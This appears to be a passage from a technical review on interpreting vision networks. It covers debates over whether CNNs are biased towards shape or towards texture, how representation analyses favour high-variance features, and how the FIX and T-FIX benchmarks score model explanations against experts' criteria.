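*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) challenged the cue-conflict experiment. The "textures" also contained colour and pieces of outline. They covered the background as well as the object, which gave them an advantage in networks that combine evidence from all positions. People answered by clicking on icons that showed each object's outline, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape.

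*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape bias score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. A higher score can therefore mean that a network has become worse at texture rather than better at shape. Kim and colleagues made separate, cleaner images of shapes and textures, and scored networks on each set by averaging 1 divided by the rank of the correct label. On these images, texture made up 49% of ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 77% on the cue-conflict images. The even split depends partly on the choice of categories, since Kim and colleagues picked ten that people recognise mainly by shape and ten mainly by texture.

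Burgert and colleagues weakened one feature at a time in 800 ordinary photographs from 16 categories, rather than putting features in conflict. To weaken global shape, they cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. For local shape, they used a 6 × 6 grid. For texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges. For colour, they converted the picture to greyscale. The table shows how much of the original accuracy remained.

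| | Global shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

By this measure, the standard ResNet-50 depended far more on local shape than on texture. The same architecture depended much less on local shape when trained with a modern recipe, so the dependence isn't built into the design.

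It also varied with the type of image. ResNet-50s trained on medical images depended more on colour than those trained on ordinary photographs did, while those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. A ranking found on photographs may therefore not hold for microscopy.

The two experiments can give different answers about the same network because one tests which feature decides the category when texture and shape conflict, and the other tests whether the network can still recognize an object without its texture. For example, a network could give a category two points for matching texture and one for matching shape, then pick the category with the most points. It would always classify a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, by two points to one, so its texture preference would be 100%. But if we removed the texture from an ordinary photograph of a cat, the network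 would still pick "cat", by one point to zero.

The definitions of texture and shape also differ. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture filled with small bottles as a texture, but Burgert and colleagues would probably count each bottle's outline as local shape. Both sets of results are consistent with a network that relies on small local patterns and is less sensitive to their arrangement, since the standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy after the 3 × 3 shuffle.

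Suppressing a feature also has side effects. Shuffling creates artificial edges along the grid lines, four inside the picture for the 3 × 3 grid and ten for the 6 × 6 grid, and these edges may cause a network to fail. The operations also weren't equally strong. By the researchers' measures, a bilateral filter left 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape, so some of the large drop for local shape may reflect a larger change to the image.

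Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for unequal strength. They described each image with hand-designed measurements of its patterns at several scales, and found the directions that best separated the 16 categories in unaltered images. Let $J$ be the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. Their index of damage is

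$$\text{SDI}=1-\frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}},$$

so if an operation lowers $J$ from 4 to 1, the index is 0.75. They blurred images to weaken texture and warped them smoothly to weaken shape. At equal values of the index, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which reverses the conclusion of Burgert and colleagues.

Replacing the shuffle and the bilateral filter, rather than matching the damage, could account for much of the reversal. Jiang and colleagues also tested one representative setting of each operation without matching, and four of the five networks lost more accuracy from blurring. Blurring also softens the edges that define local shape.

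The index is also prone to overfitting, because the researchers found the separating directions using the same 800 clean images that set $J_{\text{clean}}$, with up to 512 components. If all 512 components were pure noise, the chance formula for CCA would give an average squared correlation with the categories of $512/799\approx0.64$, which corresponds to a $J$ of about 1.8. An operation could therefore lower $J$ by moving images away from their fitted positions, even if it removed no information about their categories. Whether these networks depend more on texture or on local shape is still unsettled, and the answer may change with the operation used to remove each one.

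### Features that matter but explain little variance

Researchers can also overlook features that a network does use. In the experiment described earlier, the network computed both the easy and the hard property perfectly, but the easy one explained over 50% of the variance in the layer before the output and the hard one only about 5%. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) therefore argue that common ways of analysing representations are biased towards simple features.

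The top principal components grouped the inputs by the easy property and showed little sign of the hard one. Under RSA, a network that computed both properties looked very similar to one that computed only the easy property, and very different from one that computed only the hard property. Networks trained on the same set of hard tasks even resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs. Lampinen and colleagues noted in 2024 that sparse autoencoders may share this bias toward easy features, because they are trained to reconstruct a representation accurately, which favors the features with the most variance.

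Lampinen and colleagues argue that a measure that ignores variance would introduce another bias, because many components are noise. In their small network, all but two dimensions must be irrelevant to the output. They concede that the differences in variance reflect real differences in how the network computes the two properties, but researchers who treat variance as a measure of importance will still draw the wrong conclusions.

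Altering the representation and watching the output gives stronger evidence, but researchers usually choose what to alter with the same biased analyses. A strong intervention can also hide other causes. Suppose that a network reports a tumour if the nuclei are large or dark. Pushing the area information far upwards makes the network report a tumour in every image, which might suggest that only area matters. If the area information is instead removed from images with large, dark nuclei, the output stays the same because they are still dark, and area might seem irrelevant.

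This bias affects expert-defined features less because the researcher already knows what to look for. With enough images, a probe without a penalty can recover a linearly encoded descriptor however little variance it has. The probe can still miss a nonlinear encoding, such as the two units for elongation, so the low shape scores in cell images don't show that those networks ignore shape.

### Comparing explanations with experts' criteria

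Another approach is to check whether explanations of a model's answers refer to things that experts consider relevant. Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024), in *The FIX Benchmark*, score methods that divide an input into groups, such as regions of an image. If experts have outlined the relevant structures, the alignment of a group $g$ is its overlap with the best-matching outline $g^*$:

$$A(g)=\max_{g^*}\frac{|g\cap g^*|}{|g\cup g^*|}.$$

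Each pixel's score is the average alignment of the groups that contain it, or 0 if no group does, and the FIXScore is the average score over all pixels. Suppose an image has 100 pixels and a surgeon has outlined an organ that covers 40 of them. A group of 50 pixels that contains the whole organ has an alignment of 0.8. If it is the only group, the FIXScore is $(50\times0.8+50\times0)/100=0.4$.

Three of the benchmark's six datasets contain images. The table gives the scores for photographs of gallbladder surgery, in which surgeons had outlined the organs, and for chest X-rays, in which a network had outlined the anatomy.

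| Method of grouping pixels | Surgery | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image as one group | 0.465 | 0.215 |
| Square patches | 0.033 | 0.100 |
| Quickshift (joins similar neighbouring pixels) | 0.266 | 0.342 |
| Segment Anything (a network that outlines objects) | 0.364 | 0.315 |
| CRAFT (maps concepts found in a network) | 0.028 | 0.118 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that existing methods align poorly with expert knowledge. But on the surgery images, the best score came from leaving the image undivided. The score for a single group that covers the whole image is the share of the image inside the largest outline, so a high FIXScore doesn't necessarily mean that a method has found any features. A high score also doesn't show which features a network uses, since Quickshift groups pixels without using a network.

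*T-FIX* (Havaldar, You et al., 2025), the successor to this benchmark, scores written explanations by language models on seven tasks, two of which use images. A language model drafted the scoring criteria from the literature, and ten experts, each reviewing tasks in their own field, left about 90% of the draft unchanged. One criterion for sepsis is that an age over 65 raises the risk of rapid deterioration.

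To score an explanation, another language model splits it into separate claims and rejects any that the input doesn't support or that don't help to explain the answer. It then groups the remaining claims by criterion and rates each group as a complete match (1), a partial match (0.5) or no match (0). The T-FIXscore is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_k s_{ik},$$

where $n$ is the number of claims, including rejected ones, and $s_{ik}$ is the rating of claim $i$'s group for criterion $k$. Rejected and unrelated claims count as 0. Five claims rated 1, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0 would therefore give a score of 0.5.

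Havaldar and colleagues tested six models available in January 2026, each with four styles of prompt. Average scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.92 on the cosmology and psychology tasks, and from 0.22 to 0.77 on the medical ones. Asking a model to reason step by step didn't consistently raise scores. Most correlations between these scores and the models' accuracy were weak or not statistically significant, so a correct answer doesn't guarantee an explanation that experts would recognise.

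An explanation can meet every criterion experts set without describing how the model reached its answer. For example, it might list a patient's high temperature as a sign of sepsis when the model's prediction depends on something else. To find out whether the model used the temperature, a researcher would have to change it in the record and see whether the prediction changed.
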